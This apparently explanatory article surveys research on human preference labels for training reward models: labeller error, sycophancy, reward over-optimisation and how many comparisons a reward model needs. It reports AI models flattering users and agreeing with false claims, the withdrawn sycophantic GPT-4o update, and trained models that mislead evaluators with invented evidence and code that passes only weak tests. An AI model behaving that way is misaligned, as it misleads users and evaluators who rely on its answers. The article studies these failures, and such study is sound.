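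The team then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. For each one, labellers chose between a response that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed convincingly. They had no internet access. They also weren't the users who held the misconception, so flattery can't explain their choices. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the false response higher for 95% of all the misconceptions, perhaps partly because only the false response gave an argument.

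This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked each false response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Reinforcement learning on Claude 2 had mixed effects, increasing some forms of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so human comparisons can't be its only source.

Researchers at Meta later questioned how much of the preference for agreement is a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that call for correction. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

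| User's claim | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Differences in percentage points.*

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing was right. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models flatter because labellers teach them to. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly favoured resistance. The problem therefore depends on who is judging and what they are asked. Data made up mostly of valid claims can also do harm, because a reward model may learn from it that agreement is good in general.

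Sycophancy has persisted, whatever its source. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 research in which simple statements of opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time across seven model families.

### What OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update

A great deal of user feedback helped to make GPT-4o more sycophantic in an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

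The checks before release had the same weakness. The small group of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The company later called this the wrong decision, and the doubts of a few experts had been more informative than the much larger number of approvals from users.

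Thumbs-up ratings are especially vulnerable to flattery because the user sees no alternative response and is the person the model has just flattered. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o is also only an early assessment, without figures for how much each change contributed. The update included changes to memory and fresher data as well, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

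### Can training make errors harder to spot?

If labellers reward convincing errors, training might produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. For each story question, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience could run the program and had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

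Each group judged the models' responses to 250 questions, given before and after reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues trained the story model against two reward models, one built for this task and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Incorrect responses that people accepted, before → after |
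|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than if they had guessed. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In programming, they wrote harder-to-read code that still passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write.

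Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the claim that ordinary training causes this, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The policy received so little of each story that, in about 86–88% of examples, it lacked the information needed to determine the answer. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

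The critics repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed around 50%. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not reappear. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

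The critique removes much of the support for the idea that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't change the finding that people who read the misleading arguments accepted most of the wrong answers, even though they had the whole story and a financial incentive to be right. The faulty set-up also resembles a real problem, because labellers who can't check an answer can reward only how plausible it sounds.

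### Sources beside the answer

One remedy is to give labellers the evidence along with the response. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write answers that cited them. Labellers compared pairs of answers, each with its references, for accuracy, coherence and usefulness. They could check whether the quoted passages supported a claim instead of researching it from scratch. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes labels more accurate and more consistent.

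In 56% of comparisons, labellers preferred the best model's answers to those people had written using the same browsing tool. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. These scores were higher than GPT-3's, but they don't isolate the benefit of showing sources to labellers, because the model could also look things up.

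Sources can mislead labellers too. A passage can support a claim and still be wrong. For example, when asked whether a wish made in a dream would come true, WebGPT replied that the power of thought could make it happen. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. Citations also make answers look more authoritative. Even with sources, labellers struggled to spot subtle errors, which usually arose when the model paraphrased or combined its sources.

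### More time and more expertise

How well labellers can judge accuracy clearly depends on how much time they have. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Groups of three to five people who read without a time limit supplied the correct answers, so people can answer such questions well when they have enough time.

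More effort isn't always enough, however. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's code than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. They needed better tests rather than slightly more of them.

Expertise should help labellers recognise errors and know what to check. Nakano and colleagues note that judging facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers had missed, but they had also designed the study and checked the texts carefully, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The experienced programmers in Wen and colleagues' study still accepted nearly half of the incorrect programs that the model wrote after training. In *JudgmentBench*, the most senior lawyers were less likely than junior ones to choose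 the document intended to be better, though that study didn't measure accuracy.

None of these studies compared experts and non-experts on the same responses with the same time and tools. A developer would need that comparison before paying for specialists. A qualified labeller is more useful on questions within their field than outside it, where they rely on the same cues as everyone else. Matching prompts to labellers' expertise may therefore matter as much as hiring experts.

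### Help from AI and automatic checks

AI systems can do some of the research for labellers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. They built a fact-checking model that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web and gave a verdict. It matched the reference labels, which came from high-quality human raters, on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for labellers working alone.

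Labellers could help most where the model was least confident. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the labellers' majority 71.3%. Using human judgements for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the model's explanation, verdict and confidence led to over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting a system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving decisions to it. Showing only search results and selected evidence worked better. This helped when the model was right, did no harm when the model was wrong, and raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But as labellers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pointed towards an answer became harmful. A developer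 would have to keep testing whether the assistance was still useful.

Programs can check some answers without a labeller, but the checking is only as thorough as the tests someone has written. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write incorrect programs that passed easy tests. When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Most factual claims in ordinary prose have no equivalent of a full set of tests. A fact-checking model can be used instead, but Google DeepMind's was wrong on about one sentence in eight.

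### More labels, same mistake

Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 judgements per sentence, so their data can be used to test how much majority voting improves accuracy. If five people are each right 75.1% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority should be right about 90% of the time. In this data, the majority was right on 80.6% of sentences.

Some sentences may have been so hard that people guessed, but shared mistakes would have the same effect. For example, individuals might be right 86% of the time on four-fifths of the sentences, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them. Individual accuracy would then be about 75%, and a majority of five would be right about 82% of the time, close to what the researchers observed. With hundreds of voters, the majority would be right 80% of the time, because it would be wrong on every misleading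 sentence.

Collecting labels for new prompts doesn't remove a shared mistake either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what labellers choose. In the earlier example, 63% of labellers chose a confident falsehood over a hesitant truth. With 30 such pairs, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the observed share could fall below half. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is 3 points, and the reward model will almost certainly learn to score the falsehood higher.

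Better checking can change which response the reward model scores higher, but collecting more of the original labels cannot, however many are added. If sources or extra time let those labellers spot the error in half of the pairs instead of 30%, 55% of them would choose the accurate but hesitant response, and the reward model would learn to score it higher.

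## How much does a model gain from more comparisons?

More comparisons average out labellers' random mistakes and expose the reward model to more kinds of prompt and response, but they can't remove a bias that labellers share. Each extra comparison helps less as the dataset grows. Whether a few hundred or a few thousand can be enough depends on how quickly the benefit shrinks and on what the developer wants to teach.

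The figure of "a few hundred to a few thousand" comparisons has no obvious source. Researchers at OpenAI, MIT, Alibaba and Skywork AI have all measured how results change with the amount of data, but none of them proposes this range as a general rule or claims that a few thousand comparisons can train a general reward model. Ziegler and colleagues claimed that a model can learn a narrow behaviour, such as a cheerful style, from very little human data, by which they meant 5,000 judgements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 12 million unchecked pairs added nothing to a much smaller starting set, which is some evidence that a curated set can beat a larger, noisier one.

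### Style took less data than summaries

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human choices to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In the style tasks, labellers chose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model's continuations beat the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

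A model trained on 20,000 choices was barely better than one trained on 5,000, winning 52% of the time for happiness and 53% for description. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 choices. The descriptive model trained on 2,500 did badly, but the team attributed that to chance in reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't establish how many choices are needed.

Each of the 5,000 choices among four responses yields three comparisons, or 15,000 in all, though these aren't independent.

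GPT-2 probably needed few comparisons to learn style because its pretraining data already contained a great deal of happy and descriptive prose. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which pretrained models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. The comparisons then only had to identify a quality that the network could already represent.

In a simulated version of the task, a program that scored the sentiment of product reviews replaced the labellers. A smaller GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to score nearly as well as a model trained directly on the program's scores. Matching that model is a stricter test than asking people which of two short continuations they like. Human judges may not notice the improvement from the last 15,000 choices.

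For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues trained models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, with inconsistent results. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model in 79% of cases but beat the 30,000-label model in only 40%. On news articles, it lost narrowly to the 15,000-label model. They reported significant gains from more data on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human summary, but their figures support this only for Reddit. On news, the 15,000-label model had the highest average ROUGE score.

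Separate training runs can differ a lot, and the team could run only a few, so much of this may be noise. The tasks differed more clearly in how much it mattered which responses were labelled. For style, labels on the original model's responses worked as well as labels on more recent ones. For summaries, a model trained on 60,000 labels, including some on its own recent responses, beat one trained on 60,000 labels on the original model's responses about 65% of the time. Summarisation seems to have needed this on-policy data, whereas the original comparisons still covered the changes that a simple style made to the model's text.

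### What each doubling adds

Stiennon and colleagues got a cleaner curve by measuring the reward model instead of the finished policy. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8.

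Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3. The last of these three doublings took 32,000 new comparisons, four times as many as the first, for the same gain. If the trend continued, another five points would take about 1.5 million comparisons in total. It can't continue indefinitely, because labellers' own mistakes limit how often any reward model can match their choices. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already approaching the accuracy of a single labeller.

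In these results, the first 8,000 comparisons appear to give a large gain for their number, but the experiment didn't test smaller sets. Extending the line backwards would put 1,000 comparisons only 3.3 points below 8,000, and nothing in the data supports that estimate.

Validation accuracy also doesn't measure everything a developer needs to know. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred them 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But even after training on tens of thousands of comparisons on a single task, it still favoured longer summaries too strongly. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

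However, the same reward model generalized to news summaries. It was trained without any comparisons of them, but it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news comparisons, almost exactly as often as labellers agreed with one another.

### The 2,000-comparison threshold

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known evidence of a minimum number of comparisons. Buying enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers treated an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" reward model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

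With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and policies optimised against them gained little on the gold score. Beyond that point, all the reward models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

The small datasets also meant fewer training steps, which could have explained the poor results. To check, the team trained the reward models on the same comparisons four times instead of once. This did not change the gold score, whereas four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The poor results therefore came from having too few distinct comparisons.

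This result counts against training a general reward model on a few hundred comparisons, but the 2,000 threshold may not apply to current models. Gao and colleagues started from the GPT-3 family. Developers can now start from models trained on far more text and already trained to follow instructions, which may need fewer comparisons to learn what labellers prefer. Larger reward models should have the same advantage, but in this experiment they didn't pass the threshold with far fewer comparisons. Gao and colleagues say in a footnote that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their set-up.

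Other features of the experiment could make 2,000 too low. The gold model's judgements were always consistent, unlike those of human labellers. It was also built much like the reward models trained on its judgements, which may have made its choices easier to predict than a person's. The prompts covered a broad range of instructions, so the threshold is weak evidence of how many comparisons a single narrow behaviour needs.

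### Measuring over-optimisation

A reward model that beats chance can still be a poor guide for training. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, optimising some more heavily than others, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

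Gao and colleagues could map this rise and fall in detail because checking the gold score costs almost nothing. One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This changes what users see without retraining the policy. It moves the responses away from the starting model by a KL divergence of

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

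Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α reflects how quickly quality rises at first and β how strongly errors in the reward model pull it back. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and the gold score there is 1. If a better reward model lowered β to 0.2, the peak would move to the best of about 1,400 responses and the score to 1.25. A developer who chose the best of 1,400 with the original reward model would get 0.94, slightly less than from choosing the best of 150.

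The team derived this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β ln d), with different constants. More comparisons raised the peak and reduced over-optimisation. But the constants α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues offered no formula for how much data a given amount of optimisation needs.

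They suggest that two processes are at work. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random error, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. In the simplest case, the share of the apparent improvement that is real equals

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error).

When the error variance equals the true variance, half of the improvement in score is real. If more data cut the error variance to a third of the true variance, three-quarters of the improvement would be real. Under these assumptions, real quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. It would fall only if the reward model made more systematic errors on unfamiliar responses, such as adding points for length after extra words have stopped helping.

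Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses that failure. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold score, but they did not test this. They also assume that the reward model is equally good in every round, which a developer with only 1,000 comparisons to divide between the rounds could not expect.

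The experiment treats the gold score as the truth, so it leaves out the further over-optimisation that arises when labellers' choices don't match what they want.

### The square root of a logarithm

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula. The MIT researchers ask how much improvement any method could extract from M comparisons if the policy may move only a limited distance, K, from its starting point, measured as a KL divergence. Their answer is roughly proportional to

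√min(ln M, K).

The derivation assumes a simplified world. Every possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each new prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. After seeing the comparisons, the policy picks one of the relevant responses.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of those are relevant to the new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those yields average quality. At best, the policy finds the highest-quality response among the 2pM. The expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. This maximum grows very slowly with N, because a new draw raises it only if it is higher than all the earlier ones.

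The limit on movement restricts the policy in a similar way. Choosing the best of many responses shifts the policy further than choosing the best of a few, and a policy that moves by K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. Whichever limit is lower applies, so

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is not much higher than necessary by constructing a dataset that comes close to it. For M comparisons, they take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, so 1,000 comparisons cover 44 responses. As the amounts of data and movement grow, this dataset achieves at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of the bound. The same form holds if the labels contain random noise.

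In the simplified formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles ln M, which raises the bound by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The full formula is less favourable to small datasets when comparisons seldom help with new prompts. If only 1% of responses are relevant to any one prompt, the same increase in data raises the bound by about 80%.

Reward models routinely generalise from responses they have seen to similar ones they haven't, but the theory rules this out by assuming that responses are independent. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. A real reward model could therefore do better than the bound suggests, which makes the experimental results more important than the proof.

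### Testing the 2026 formula

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the labeller. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into LMArena, generated 600 responses to each with a small Qwen3 model, and divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then had each reward model choose the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest average quality it reached at any N.

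They fitted four possible curves to the results. R² measures the fit, with 1 being perfect.

| Reward model and labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. They are much less decisive between √(ln M) and ln M, which have nearly the same shape over this range; under both, the additional gain shrinks quickly as M grows. The two fit equally well for the smallest reward model, and √(ln M) fits statistically significantly better only with exact labels and the larger reward models.

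In the noisy condition, 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones, about twice the error rate estimated for OpenAI's labellers in 2020. But the errors here were mostly on pairs of similar quality, where they do less damage. Quality still rose with the amount of data much as it did with exact labels.

The fit also casts some doubt on the 2,000-comparison threshold. Given the spacing the researchers describe, about three of the ten dataset sizes were at or below 2,000. A flat stretch followed by a sudden rise should have made the fit poor, but no such pattern is obvious, even for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters.

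The smallest datasets, however, covered unusually few prompts. The researchers kept all 300 comparisons for each prompt and varied M by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons came from two prompts and 300,000 from 1,000. A developer with 600 comparisons would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts, which might well produce a better reward model. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of adding prompts and comparisons, not the separate effect of each.

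The result is also a best case, because the study found the ideal value of N using the true quality scores, which a developer doesn't have. The study did not test human labels or train a policy by reinforcement learning, and lists both as future work. A formula for average quality also doesn't show how a model behaves on particular prompts.

### Stopping earlier with less data

According to Aouad and colleagues, the limit K should scale with ln(pM). A lower limit wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while a higher one risks over-optimisation.

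By the simplified formula, 1,000 comparisons justify half as much KL divergence as 1,000,000. If choosing the best of 10,000 responses were right with the larger dataset, choosing the best of only about 160 would be right with the smaller one. The formula leaves out a constant, so a developer can't use it alone to calculate how many responses to choose from.

A developer cannot carry a limit on KL divergence over from one method to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement. In their experiments, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as ending the training early. The penalty did not produce a better policy at any given distance, although they warn that this could depend on the settings.

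Developers have to collect more human judgements to find the peak, as Stiennon and colleagues did, and these judgements also cost money. A project with 500 comparisons for training might need hundreds more to find out when to stop.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Human comparisons are too expensive to extend these curves very far, so the Qwen team at Alibaba used votes from the Stack Exchange forums instead (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WorldPM*). They paired answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes, and treated the one with more votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million comparisons, which they used to train reward models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

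Whether more data helped depended on the kind of test:

- **Flawed answers.** All the reward models became steadily better at rejecting responses that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off the topic.
- **Questions with a correct answer.** On tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, the largest model improved consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
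- **General preferences.** No model became better at predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena's voters, HelpSteer2's trained labellers or GPT-4. Its loss soon levelled off or even rose.

The team's analysis of answer length helps explain the first of these results. In most of the forum pairs, the preferred answer was also the longer one. Very early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer was preferred, but only 57% of those where the shorter one was. Its accuracy then stayed about the same on the longer-preferred pairs, while on the shorter-preferred pairs it rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

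The reward model thus learned the easy, usually correct cue first and used most of the remaining data to learn when that cue fails. A developer who stops after a few thousand comparisons may get a reward model that has respectable overall accuracy but has learned few of the exceptions. Datasets with more balanced lengths might shorten this process, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

Length may also partly explain the failure on general preferences. As training continued, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, while Chatbot Arena's voters and GPT-4 still seemed to favour them. Adjusting for style made the largest model look better than the medium-sized one on most of these tests, but performance still did not improve with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters also disagree about other qualities with the people or models whose preferences the tests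 measure.

The forum-trained models then served as a starting point for training on more conventional datasets. HelpSteer2 provided about 7,000 comparisons, and a collection called RLHFlow provided about 800,000. The figures below are accuracies for the 72-billion-parameter reward model, adjusted for style.

| Test | 7,000 only | 7,000 after forum votes | 800,000 only | 800,000 after forum votes |
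|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Polished but wrong answers | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4% | 70.3% | 60.5% | 60.0% |

The reward model trained on forum votes and then on 7,000 comparisons came close in mathematics and code to the one trained only on 800,000 comparisons, and was better at rejecting polished but wrong answers. Training on the forum votes first helped much less with the larger dataset. This is encouraging for anyone who can afford only a few thousand human comparisons, provided they can start from a reward model already trained on millions of cheaper ones.

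The two datasets differ in more than size, so the table doesn't measure what 793,000 extra comparisons would do. In the last row, for example, the reward models trained on the larger dataset scored about nine points worse on harmlessness, most likely because the comparisons in that dataset favour something else.

### Checked and unchecked data

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI tested the effect of quality on an even larger scale. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models, and tried to work out which labels to trust.

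The team began with an existing set of about 80,000 comparisons, and people checked part of it under strict rules. The checkers had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. The team then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human-checked labels. Wherever the reward model was wrong or unsure, the team looked for similar comparisons in the unchecked data, up to eight for each mistake. Language models labelled these, guided by examples that people had checked. After eight rounds, the team had about a million comparisons.

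Reward models and language models automatically kept, rejected or relabelled the remaining data, leaving 26 million comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

An earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million comparisons, provides the most direct evidence about quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the starting set did not improve the reward model. When the team added checked comparisons instead, the model kept improving, most of all in the automatic stage, which added the most data. Both curation and scale mattered, so the result doesn't support stopping at a small set. In the final training run on this version, the reward model passed the previous best after 1.8% of the data, but that is still about 290,000 comparisons, and choosing them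 depended on the whole process before that run.

Many of the rejected labels seem to have been worse than random. After the team reversed the rejected labels that its checks contradicted, adding those comparisons raised the final model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. If the labels had been random, they would have been just as random after being reversed.

The same work provides some evidence that more data can help with general preferences. Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.2 on a test based on Chatbot Arena votes, and the new one scored 77.3. The levelling-off that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore be a limit of forum votes rather than of preference data in general. Skywork's sources may also resemble that test more closely than a question-and-answer forum does.

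Liu and colleagues found that, in the first round, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. They then compared three ways of doing the human checking, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What labellers had to work with | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
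| The same, with notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each method used a different subset of the data, and the choice of subset alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The gain from labellers who saw only the conversation and the responses is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. The gain from the full rules is far too large for the choice of subset to explain, and it came from giving labellers better ways to check each comparison.

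## When has a small, careful set beaten a larger one?

A wrong label does more harm than a missing one because it cancels a correct label elsewhere in the dataset. If the errors are random, you can easily calculate how many extra labels would make up for them.

### What accuracy is worth

Suppose that labellers who never made mistakes would slightly favour responses that cite a source, choosing them in a share 1/2 + t of comparisons. Real labellers record the right choice with probability a and the wrong one otherwise. The share of labels favouring the response with a source is then

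a(1/2 + t) + (1 − a)(1/2 − t) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t.

Errors therefore shrink the tilt that the reward model has to detect by a factor of 2a − 1. The chance variation in the share doesn't shrink with it. For n labels its standard deviation is still about 1/(2√n), so the tilt is 2t(2a − 1)√n times as large as the variation. With m error-free labels, the ratio would be 2t√m. The two are equal when

m = n(2a − 1)².

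By this rule, 1,000 comparisons at 85% accuracy are worth 490 error-free ones. At 65% accuracy, 1,000 are worth only 90, so a developer would need about 5,400 to match the first set, and at 50% accuracy no number would be enough.

When labellers choose between two responses, (2a − 1)² also equals twice the rate at which two labellers agree, minus one. OpenAI's labellers agreed 72% of the time in 2020, so 1,000 of their comparisons are worth about 440 error-free ones.

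The rule assumes that each comparison is only weak evidence about what the reward model is learning, and that errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. It doesn't apply to systematic bias, which extra labels of the same kind can't remove.

### New prompts or second opinions

A developer with money for 3,000 judgements could have three people judge each of 1,000 pairs, or one person judge each of 3,000. If each person is right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. The 1,000 pairs are then worth about 770 error-free comparisons, while the 3,000 pairs with single labels are worth 1,470.

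At any level of labeller accuracy a, collecting three times as many pairs adds more value than having three people label each pair and taking the majority vote. If d = 2a − 1 for a single label, the equivalent for a majority of three is d(3 − d²)/2. A dataset's value scales with the square of this figure, so voting multiplies the value by (3 − d²)²/4, which is never more than 2.25, whereas tripling the number of pairs triples the value. New prompts also expose the reward model to more of what people ask.

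Measuring how people divide on a single pair takes even more labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating the division to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take 81 labels if people split 70 to 30, and 97 if they split evenly. A reward model doesn't need this precision on each pair because it pools evidence from similar pairs.

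The calculation leaves out the cost of finding a new prompt and the time a labeller takes to understand it. Second opinions also have uses beyond training, such as building a reliable test set, catching careless labellers and finding ambiguous instructions. NVIDIA bought several opinions on every response and produced the best-known example of a small dataset beating larger ones.

### How NVIDIA built HelpSteer2

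*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their conversations with ChatGPT. The team sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly from them and gave the most complex prompts extra weight. It left out code and languages other than English because its labellers weren't qualified to judge them.

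Labellers rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. If those still differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the team dropped the prompt, which removed about 10% of the data. Scale AI supplied around 1,000 labellers, had at least two people review each set of ratings, and removed the work of labellers who often disagreed with others.

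The team measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first ratings to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the instructions and Scale AI tightened its checks, then to 0.791 after the final removals. Part of the rise is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement even if the remaining ones are no more accurate.

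The ten thousand pairs also took far more than ten thousand judgements. At the reported average of 3.41 labellers per response, the final dataset needed about 73,000 sets of five ratings. NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations they collected.

### The same base model on four datasets

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the five ratings and used a weighted sum of its predictions as the score. They tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, using 2,985 prompts. Their model, built on NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter language model Nemotron-4, reached 92.0%, the highest result on the main part of the test as of 12 June 2024.

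They also trained the smaller Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2 and three older datasets. These included Open Assistant, which came from volunteers around the world, and NVIDIA's first HelpSteer, from 2023.

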